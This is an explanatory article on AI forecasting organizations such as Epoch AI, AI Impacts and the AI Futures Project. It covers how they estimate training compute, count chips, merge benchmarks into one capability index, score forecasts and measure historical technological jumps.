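# AI forecasting organizations and their methods

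## What AI forecasting groups do and how the field formed

AI forecasting means estimating how fast artificial intelligence will improve, when it will reach particular milestones, and how it will affect the economy and society. A few organizations produce most of the published forecasts and the data behind them. The specialists among them are small nonprofits, some with fewer than ten staff. A large philanthropic foundation, a team of forecasters for hire, and the research departments of investment banks and consultancies also publish in the field.

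### What the groups publish

Much of the work is record-keeping. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, maintains public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. In its account of the year 2025, Epoch AI (2026) describes using satellite images and permit records to estimate the computing power, electricity use and construction schedules of large data centers. Epoch also tracks training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite Epoch's estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Three years at that pace multiply it by somewhere between 64 and 125. (Their review comes from the research organization RAND. Language models drafted most of the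 text, and RAND staff directed the work and checked the citations against the originals.)

Other groups publish probabilities. Samotsvety Forecasting, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, pooled its members' judgments in January 2023 and estimated about a 28 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI by 2030, as Sarma and colleagues report. AGI is roughly AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

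Forecasters who distrust a direct guess at a date build a model that breaks the question into several smaller guesses. Ajeya Cotra built one in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It used estimates of how much computation biological systems such as the human brain perform to estimate the training compute that a transformative AI might need, then projected when someone could afford that much. The median answer was around 2050. Two years later, after faster progress than the first version had assumed, Cotra moved it to around 2040. Anyone can inspect the arithmetic, but modest changes to the inputs can shift the result by decades.

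A scenario is a story about one possible future, with dates. The AI Futures Project published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI systems that write code begin to speed up AI research in 2027, and AI far beyond human ability follows by early 2028. The group also runs role-playing exercises based on its scenarios. Sessions last about four hours, and 8 to 14 people play parts such as the US president or the head of the leading AI company (AI Futures Project, 2025).

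Economic projections estimate how AI will affect growth, investment and jobs. Investment banks and consultancies publish them, and so does Epoch, whose GATE model links spending on AI hardware and research to automation, automation to output, and output to further spending. In Epoch's runs, more than a fifth of the economy's yearly output can be reinvested in AI. As of January 2026, Epoch still listed calibrating the model on real-world data as future work, so the figure illustrates how this feedback could work but is a weak guide to actual investment.

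These products serve as inputs to one another. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch that the project took its figure for the recent rate of software progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model ability that Epoch builds by combining many benchmarks. A mistake in a dataset can therefore carry over into a timeline, and then into a scenario whose readers don't see the underlying numbers.

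Executives of AI companies also make predictions, and some expect AGI within one to four years. But a company that predicts its next product is describing its own plans. It has information that outsiders lack, some power to make the prediction come true, and a reason to impress investors. The forecasting groups try to forecast the whole industry, mostly from public evidence, and they usually publish their reasoning so that others can dispute it. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, writes that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. The groups are not completely separate from the companies. OpenAI commissioned Epoch's best-known mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's report on AI in 2030.

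### How to read a forecast

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a set of probabilities that an event will happen by various dates. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. His median, the date by which he thought it had an even chance of happening, was therefore 2060. The remaining third covers dates after 2100 and the possibility that it never happens.

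A forecast's median year can differ from its most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 percent to the years before 2027, 25 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, and spreads the other 45 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2028. *AI 2027* was a similar case. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a writer who worked on the scenario, the median of its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had slipped to 2028 before publication. The team kept the title partly because 2027 was still his most likely year, and partly because changing it would have been inconvenient. Other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s.

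Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to resolve the question, which means deciding what happened by a rule the organizers set beforehand. Writing that rule often narrows the question. For example, the forecasting platform Metaculus asks when AGI will arrive, and to make the answer checkable, it uses criteria that set a lower bar than many common definitions. Sarma and colleagues think the lower bar probably makes the platform's dates earlier than those from expert surveys. In early 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was about 2033.

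Once enough questions have resolved, it is possible to check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration alone is a low standard, because someone who gives the long-run average for every question can meet it without telling anyone much. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, also rewards forecasters for committing themselves. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

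Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave 80, 30 and 90 percent on three questions, and only the first and third events happened. The squared gaps between p and o are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and their average is about 0.047. If the third event had not happened, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.31. That one confident mistake would have made the score worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 percent every time.

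No forecast of AGI has a Brier score, because the question has not resolved. A good record on questions about next year is some evidence of judgment, but nobody has shown that it carries over to questions about 2045. Forecasters therefore pay close attention to things they can measure now, such as the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and works out the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had about an even chance of completing tasks that take skilled people nearly five hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

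METR found that the time horizon of leading models, the length of software tasks they can complete, measured in human working time, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to 40 hours, a working week, in 21 months. This projection assumes that the trend continues and covers only software tasks, so using it to predict a date for AGI requires further argument.

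A forecast also needs a definition of its target, and the groups do not share one. Sarma and colleagues list eight. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that perform most economically valuable work. The AI Futures Project has used a stricter standard, an AI at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Open Philanthropy preferred to define its target by the size of the effect on the world. The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than any evidence about AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labor was 2116. Those descriptions are close in meaning, which suggests that much of the 69-year gap comes from how the questions were framed.

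Some forecasters also appear to disagree only because they are predicting different stages. A system may exist inside a company well before it is widely used, and wide use may come well before any measurable effect on wages or growth. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right.

### How the niche formed

Universities took up AI forecasting first. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire from the University of Oxford to four groups of experts, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Polls like this record opinion at one point in time, and nobody had the job of keeping the evidence current or working out what it implied.

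Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. The organization says that it grew out of an experiment in comparing charitable causes through structured arguments, and that it turned to AI when its founders noticed how little research existed on a question that affected so many decisions, including their own. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported that AI Impacts was offering members of the public $50 to $500 for good historical examples of sudden technological progress.

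Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, took up forecasting because it had to decide how much to spend on AI. Its staff first presented the case for transformative AI to researchers and economists but, according to Karnofsky, could not state the arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute them. So they wrote long technical reports, mostly between 2020 and 2023, and paid outside specialists to review many of them. Karnofsky thought the case held up. The reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points, but in his judgment no objection showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus.

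Samotsvety came out of competitive forecasting. EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* names Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland as its main founders. The group's *Team achievements* lists first place in the 2020 season of the forecasting tournament CSET-Foretell. The team won again in 2021 and now takes consulting requests.

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled data on machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Early in 2022 they published a study of the training compute of more than 100 models, and in April seven of them founded the organization. In its launch post, Epoch said it aimed to produce the tools and data that a proper field of AI forecasting would need.

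The Forecasting Research Institute announced its launch in December 2022, with the psychologist Philip Tetlock as chief scientist. Tetlock's earlier tournaments had tested forecasting under clean experimental conditions and identified superforecasters, whose forecasts were among the most accurate. The new institute wanted to find out how well the method worked for rare events and distant dates. Its founders had just finished a first attempt, a tournament on threats to humanity with more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters.

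The AI Futures Project is the youngest of the nonprofits. Kokotajlo forecast the years up to 2026 in a 2021 blog post, and OpenAI hired him a year later. While he worked there, he could not speculate freely in public, and he did not publish the sequel he had promised. According to his profile on the project's blog, he left in mid-2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He started the project that summer to write the sequel.

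His case shows one reason why the work settled outside the companies. Karnofsky's reason was that building a technology and forecasting it are separate skills, even though developers have some of the relevant knowledge. He compared asking AI developers when transformative AI will come to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

Universities were also a poor fit because the question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economic history and the philosophy of probability, and no degree or job title covers all of these. Karnofsky compared the work to an election forecast, which uses some of the same material as academic political science but is a different product. Most results still appear on blogs, forums and the groups' own websites, where they earn young academics little credit. People and money came instead largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do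 the most good with limited resources. AI Impacts describes itself as part of that community, and both Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute announced their founding on the movement's main forum.

Karnofsky acknowledged at the time that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he argued that waiting for hundreds of experts to form a consensus would waste years that might matter. Five years later, Sarma and colleagues still found few independent models and no systematic attempts to reproduce the influential ones.

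| Group | Founded | Main output | Main method | Latest size or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Surveys of AI researchers; studies of past technologies | Expert surveys, historical cases | One researcher and two support staff |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | AI forecasting work since 2016 | Long technical reports | Compute-based and economic models | Active funder; at work on a new timelines analysis in 2025 |
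| Samotsvety Forecasting | By 2020 | Probability forecasts | Pooled judgment of selected forecasters | Open to consulting requests |
| Epoch AI | April 2022 | Datasets, benchmarks, trend reports | Data collection and extrapolation | 21 full-time staff in 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | December 2022 (announced) | Tournaments and expert panels | Structured forecasts from experts and superforecasters | Active; also covers biological and nuclear risk |
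| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Scenarios and a timeline model | Simulation, judgment, role-playing exercises | Seven staff |

Several people have worked for or advised more than one of these groups. Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts before OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists him as a research advisor. Lifland went from Samotsvety to the AI Futures Project, and Tegan McCaslin went from AI Impacts to the founding team of the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who wrote several of Open Philanthropy's main reports, sit on Epoch's board. When two of these groups publish similar dates, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

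## Epoch AI's data on models, computing power and hardware

Epoch's most widely used trends come from its database of AI models. By late November 2026 the database held more than 3,700 models, the earliest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Most readers know this work through a single growth rate, such as the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. To calculate such a rate, Epoch's staff have to decide which models to count and what to assume when a company has published nothing.

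### How a model enters the database

Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week. Staff add others they find in the news, company announcements, benchmark results and the bibliographies of important papers. A major release normally appears within two weeks, but an obscure one can take months.

According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies for the database if reliable documents show that it existed, it learns from data, and someone trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, is included even though it has no paper of its own. A historically important theoretical work on similar systems is excluded because it reports no trained model.

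Staff then decide whether the model is "notable". Any one of these is enough:

- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognized benchmark
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- historical significance, or a staff judgment that the model matters as much as the others

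About 30 percent of the entries pass. When a developer releases a family of models, Epoch prefers the one that used the most compute.

Epoch's definitions sometimes differ between pages. One page gives the citation threshold as 1,000 instead of 5,000. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a "frontier" model as one in the top 10 by training compute when it came out, while *Records* uses the top 5. Anyone reusing a chart has to check which rule produced it. Coverage is also uneven. It is best for language and vision models since 2018, and in June 2026 only 215 entries dated from before 2010.

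A finished entry lists the model's developer, date, size, training data and hardware, where known. It also has a notes field where staff write out the calculation behind each estimate, so outsiders who disagree can redo it.

### Two formulas for training compute

Only 38 percent of the entries have a figure for training compute. If the developer published one, Epoch copies it. Otherwise staff estimate it in one of two main ways, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, all later involved in founding Epoch, had already summarized for other researchers. One method counts the operations that the training must have required:

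Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If the developer runs through the same data more than once, the token count includes every pass.

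Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, which developers publish less often than the total.

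The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, large runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, is one of the few cases where both methods work. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. At a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second and 40 percent utilization, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9 percent, which is very good agreement for this kind of work.

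Most models are documented in much less detail. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI reported only that training took roughly as much work as a single V100 chip does in 2,500 days. Epoch assumed a 16-bit number format and 30 percent utilization and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50 percent, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²². The number format can matter more, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the estimate could vary by a factor of four because the format and the chip's setup are unknown. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, since the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilization. The database has a measured utilization figure, in its preferred form, for only 63 models.

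For some recent models whose developers have published neither the size nor the hardware, Epoch can estimate compute from benchmark scores. Staff use models whose compute they know to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then read off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. This works only if the new model's developer uses compute about as efficiently as the developers of the models on the curve. Epoch tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because they are derived from those scores.

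Each entry then gets a confidence label. Epoch defines each label as a 90 percent interval, a range that should contain the true value about nine times in ten.

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | The developer published the figure, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | 10 times higher or lower | An important detail is missing, such as the number format |
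| Speculative | 31 times higher or lower | Staff infer hardware and training time from secondhand reports, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 |

These ranges are wide. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP covers a range from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes more than four years to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

### Fitting a trend

To turn entries into a growth rate, a researcher plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line:

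log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

Compute multiplies by 10ᵇ each year, where b is the slope, so a slope of 0.65 means compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. On this scale, an estimate that is three times too high is only about half a unit too high. With hundreds of points and errors in both directions, most of the errors cancel.

The choice of models can distort the trend more. Suppose the largest model of 2022 used 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest of 2024 used 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is fivefold growth a year. If the sample also includes a small but influential model from each year, with 10²² and 4 × 10²² FLOP, a line through all four points shows growth of only about 3.2 times a year, because the smaller models' compute grew more slowly. "Frontier" and "notable" trends can differ for this reason, and a forecaster interested in the most capable systems will usually want the frontier trend.

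The notability rule can also bias a compute trend upward. A small model from last year has had less time to collect 5,000 citations than one from 2019. Recent entries are therefore more likely to have qualified through high cost or a benchmark record, and such models tend to use more compute. Epoch AI acknowledges a related problem in its projections of how many models will pass a given compute threshold, because models with less compute are less likely to be notable or to have any public documentation.

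In a study of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI tested whether the trend depends on how many models count as frontier. It fitted the trend separately to the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models, and the slopes did not differ significantly. Starting the trend in 2017, 2018 or 2019 also made little difference. The share of growth attributed to the rising number of chips per training run varied more, at about 48 percent for the top 5 and 40 percent for the top 10. The similar slopes are good evidence that the frontier trend does not depend on one arbitrary cutoff, but they are not evidence that it matches the trend for notable models, because all three groups contain only very large models.

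### Counting chips and data centers

Training compute describes single models. To find out how much computing power exists in total, Epoch estimates how many AI chips each major designer has sold. Companies rarely publish that number, but they have to report revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation for Nvidia, the largest seller. Staff take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, divide it among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and then divide each model's share by its estimated price.

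Epoch estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation through October 2025, excluding the versions for China. The number of chips this implies depends heavily on the assumed price. It is 4.2 million at $30,000 per chip, or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, again excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for Hopper but about 15 percent too low for Blackwell. Epoch suggests that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong chip generation or assumed Blackwell prices that were too high.

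The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that staff found a bug that had inflated some of the prices. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to where it had started. That was a reasonable use of new information, but because they adjusted the model to fit Nvidia's figure, the match is no longer an independent test of the model.

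Epoch's methods for other companies depend on what information is public. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings, then estimates the price per chip from the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a sales volume the company disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts.

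Chips differ in speed, so Epoch converts chip counts into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, roughly 65 percent more than in the quarter before. Because the new chips were faster, the computing power it shipped doubled, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) give the latest estimate for the whole market in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. They found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had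 not yet appeared in the company's reported sales.

In Epoch's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. This is faster than the growth in sales, which is 2.5 times a year, because total capacity is the sum of all the chips sold so far and its average growth since 2022 includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing at the same rate, growth in total capacity should settle toward that rate too. It seems to be doing so, since Epoch's figure for the most recent year is 2.6. Anyone who extends the seven-month doubling into the future is assuming that the surge will return.

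Sales data don't show where AI chips end up, so Epoch has started using customs records to find out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that these records suggest 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Forecasters need this information because a company can train models only on chips it owns or rents.

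For individual data centers, Epoch uses its satellite images and permit records to estimate the electricity supply, which limits the number of chips. Epoch's formula for the power that a training run draws shows the connection:

Power = chips × power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server multiplies that by about 1.82, and cooling and other losses at a modern site multiply it by about 1.08, for a total of roughly 1,380 watts per chip. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 73,000 H100s. The same site would have more computing power if its chips did more work per watt. Estimating a site's computing power from outside therefore requires knowing the type of chip as well as the power supply, and the chip type is harder to see from above. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the record capacity of a single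 data center was doubling every seven months.

### Merging benchmarks into one scale

Besides computing power, which is an input, forecasters want to measure what models can do. No single benchmark can track this over the whole period, because leading models get nearly full marks on old tests and older models get almost nothing right on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem with a method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

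The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score depends on the gap between them:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The parameter s is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. When a model's capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, the expected score is 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once.

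This method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose s is 1 throughout. Model A scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above A, and 50 percent on a hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2 units harder than the easy one. Model C was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73 percent, which puts it 1 unit above B. C is therefore 3 units above A, although they share no benchmark. The comparison depends on B's scores, the only link between them, and on the assumption that both benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at science, its single capability score describes neither skill well.

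The scale's zero point and unit size are set by convention, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. It had earlier found that the growth rate nearly doubled around April 2024, about when companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up that year, by about 40 percent.

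In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. A year before, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range of almost 7 points equals about half a year of progress at the usual pace, so small gaps between models mean little. The 20-point difference between these two models also calls for some caution, because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method that same November to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly.

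Anthropic computes its own version of the index with added internal benchmarks, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

An index like this needs tests that the best models still fail, and Epoch develops some of its own. FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned, is a set of several hundred original problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch keeps almost all of them unpublished so that the answers are unlikely to appear in models' training data. The easier problems are at the level of a strong undergraduate, and the hardest can take a specialist days. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The answers are often large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a correct guess is very unlikely.

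This design makes grading fast and objective, but it leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as proving things and deciding which questions are worth asking. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct result it reached through a shortcut or a pattern that happened to hold. A newer set, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, uses questions that mathematicians had not solved when Epoch chose them, so there was no answer key for a model to memorize, and a correct solution is itself a research result.

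### What happens when companies stop publishing

Epoch's compute estimates depend on what developers disclose, and leading companies disclose much less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, and competitors have mostly done the same. Across the database, Epoch knows the number of chips for 23 percent of models and the training time for 15 percent. Some developers offer only hints, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

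In December 2026 Anthropic gave a rare indication of how far off outside estimates of its models' computing use were. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for measuring and limiting the pace of AI development. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, gave the same figure that day.

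Vladimir Nesov, an outside commenter, quickly revised his estimates of Anthropic's training compute in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He wrote that he had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He halved his hardware estimate, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also suspected that he had assumed the wrong number format, which matters because chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. He added that "most" models allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest may still have passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

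Nesov's estimate, which came from outside Epoch, shows the usual size of the problem. If the true figure was just under 10²⁶, he was about three times too high. Epoch's ranges allow for errors of that size, since a factor of three is the limit for a "confident" estimate and the other two labels have much wider limits. Errors that mostly go in the same direction are a bigger worry. Random errors cancel out when a researcher fits a trend, but if most estimates for recent models are too high, the trend line becomes too steep. If estimated compute grows fivefold a year for five years and the last estimate is three times too high, the true growth was about fourfold a year. Over two years, the same error would make growth of less than threefold a year look like fivefold. Long-term trends are therefore fairly reliable, but claims that growth has recently sped up or slowed down are not.

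Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores are especially likely to be too high. Epoch assumes that a new model needed about as much compute as earlier models with similar scores, but a company that has found better training methods can reach those scores with less. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but outsiders can't easily tell how efficient a secretive company has become.

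Even a correct figure for total training compute can mislead, because it counts all operations equally. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Yet on Anthropic's version of the ECI, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and the later o3 149, as Faisal reports, although all three were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text but scored only 137. An operation spent on reasoning training evidently improved capability much more than one spent on pretraining. Reasoning compute was also growing about tenfold every three to five months, a pace that could not last once it made up a large share of the total.

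Kaplan's figures also affect estimates of progress in software. Forecasters often use effective compute, training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose a year's gain in capability would have required 15 times as much compute without better algorithms. If actual compute grew fivefold, better algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of three. If it grew only 2.5 times, they account for a factor of six. Epoch AI already thought that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and called the existing estimates incredibly uncertain. Lower compute figures for Claude would raise those estimates. A forecaster who expects shortages of chips or electricity to slow AI down should then expect a smaller slowdown, because more of the recent progress came from better algorithms and data, which don't depend on more chips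 or electricity.

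## AI Impacts and the search for sudden jumps in past technologies

Epoch's growth rates help forecasters only while progress stays close to the trend. If a new system leapt far ahead of the trend, dates forecast from it would be too late, and governments would have little time to react. A sudden lead could also give the system's owner a great deal of power. People who worry about AI have argued for years over how likely such a leap is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) looked for evidence in how often other technologies had leapt ahead of their own trends.

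### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers began by collecting about ninety suggested examples through social media, personal contacts, their cash bounty and Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt changes. At the end of 2019, around fifty possible cases were still unexamined or unfinished, many for lack of data.

The researchers then had to decide what to measure. A better cotton gin, the machine that removes seeds from cotton, might raise the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaning it, or change the number of injuries. A jump in one of these measures may not appear in the others. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers favored metrics that had good data and looked likely to contain a jump. They left out measures, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, that would jump for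 uninteresting reasons.

At each data point, they worked out what the earlier points alone would have led someone to expect. They assumed straight-line or exponential growth unless the data very clearly followed another curve. The size of a jump is the number of years by which the new point came early. For straight-line growth:

Jump in years = (new value − last value) / previous growth per year − years since last value

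Suppose a metric stood at 600 units and had been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only 5 years passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. If the earlier trend was instead exponential, with growth of a third of a percent a year (2 units on 600), going from 600 to 800 would take about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

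Because the formula subtracts the time that passed, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. This check is sensible because almost any new point will depart from the trend line when data are sparse or erratic, but it follows no formula and eliminates most of the jumps.

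### What they found

The group investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, spread across 20 of the trends. Of these jumps, 39 were large and 20 were robust, but only 14 were both. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can set records on several metrics.

| Year | Event | Metric | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
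| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First nonstop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
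| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons made the largest jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*. Describing this as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress makes sense only if the earlier trend was exponential. Explosive power had doubled twice in a thousand years, and at that rate the eleven further doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take more than five thousand years. On a linear trend, the same increase would take about three million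 years, so the jump is clear either way.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though the cost data are weak. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggested a physical reason for the jump in explosive power. Nuclear reactions store about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones, with a wide empty gap between the two. No one could have crossed that gap gradually by making better chemical explosives.

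The telegraph result also depends on the metric. Before 1858, news crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took more than a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts measured the time for a 140-character message, which produces the jump of 2,085 years. But at the cable's speed, a text longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* also notes that the cable failed after six weeks.

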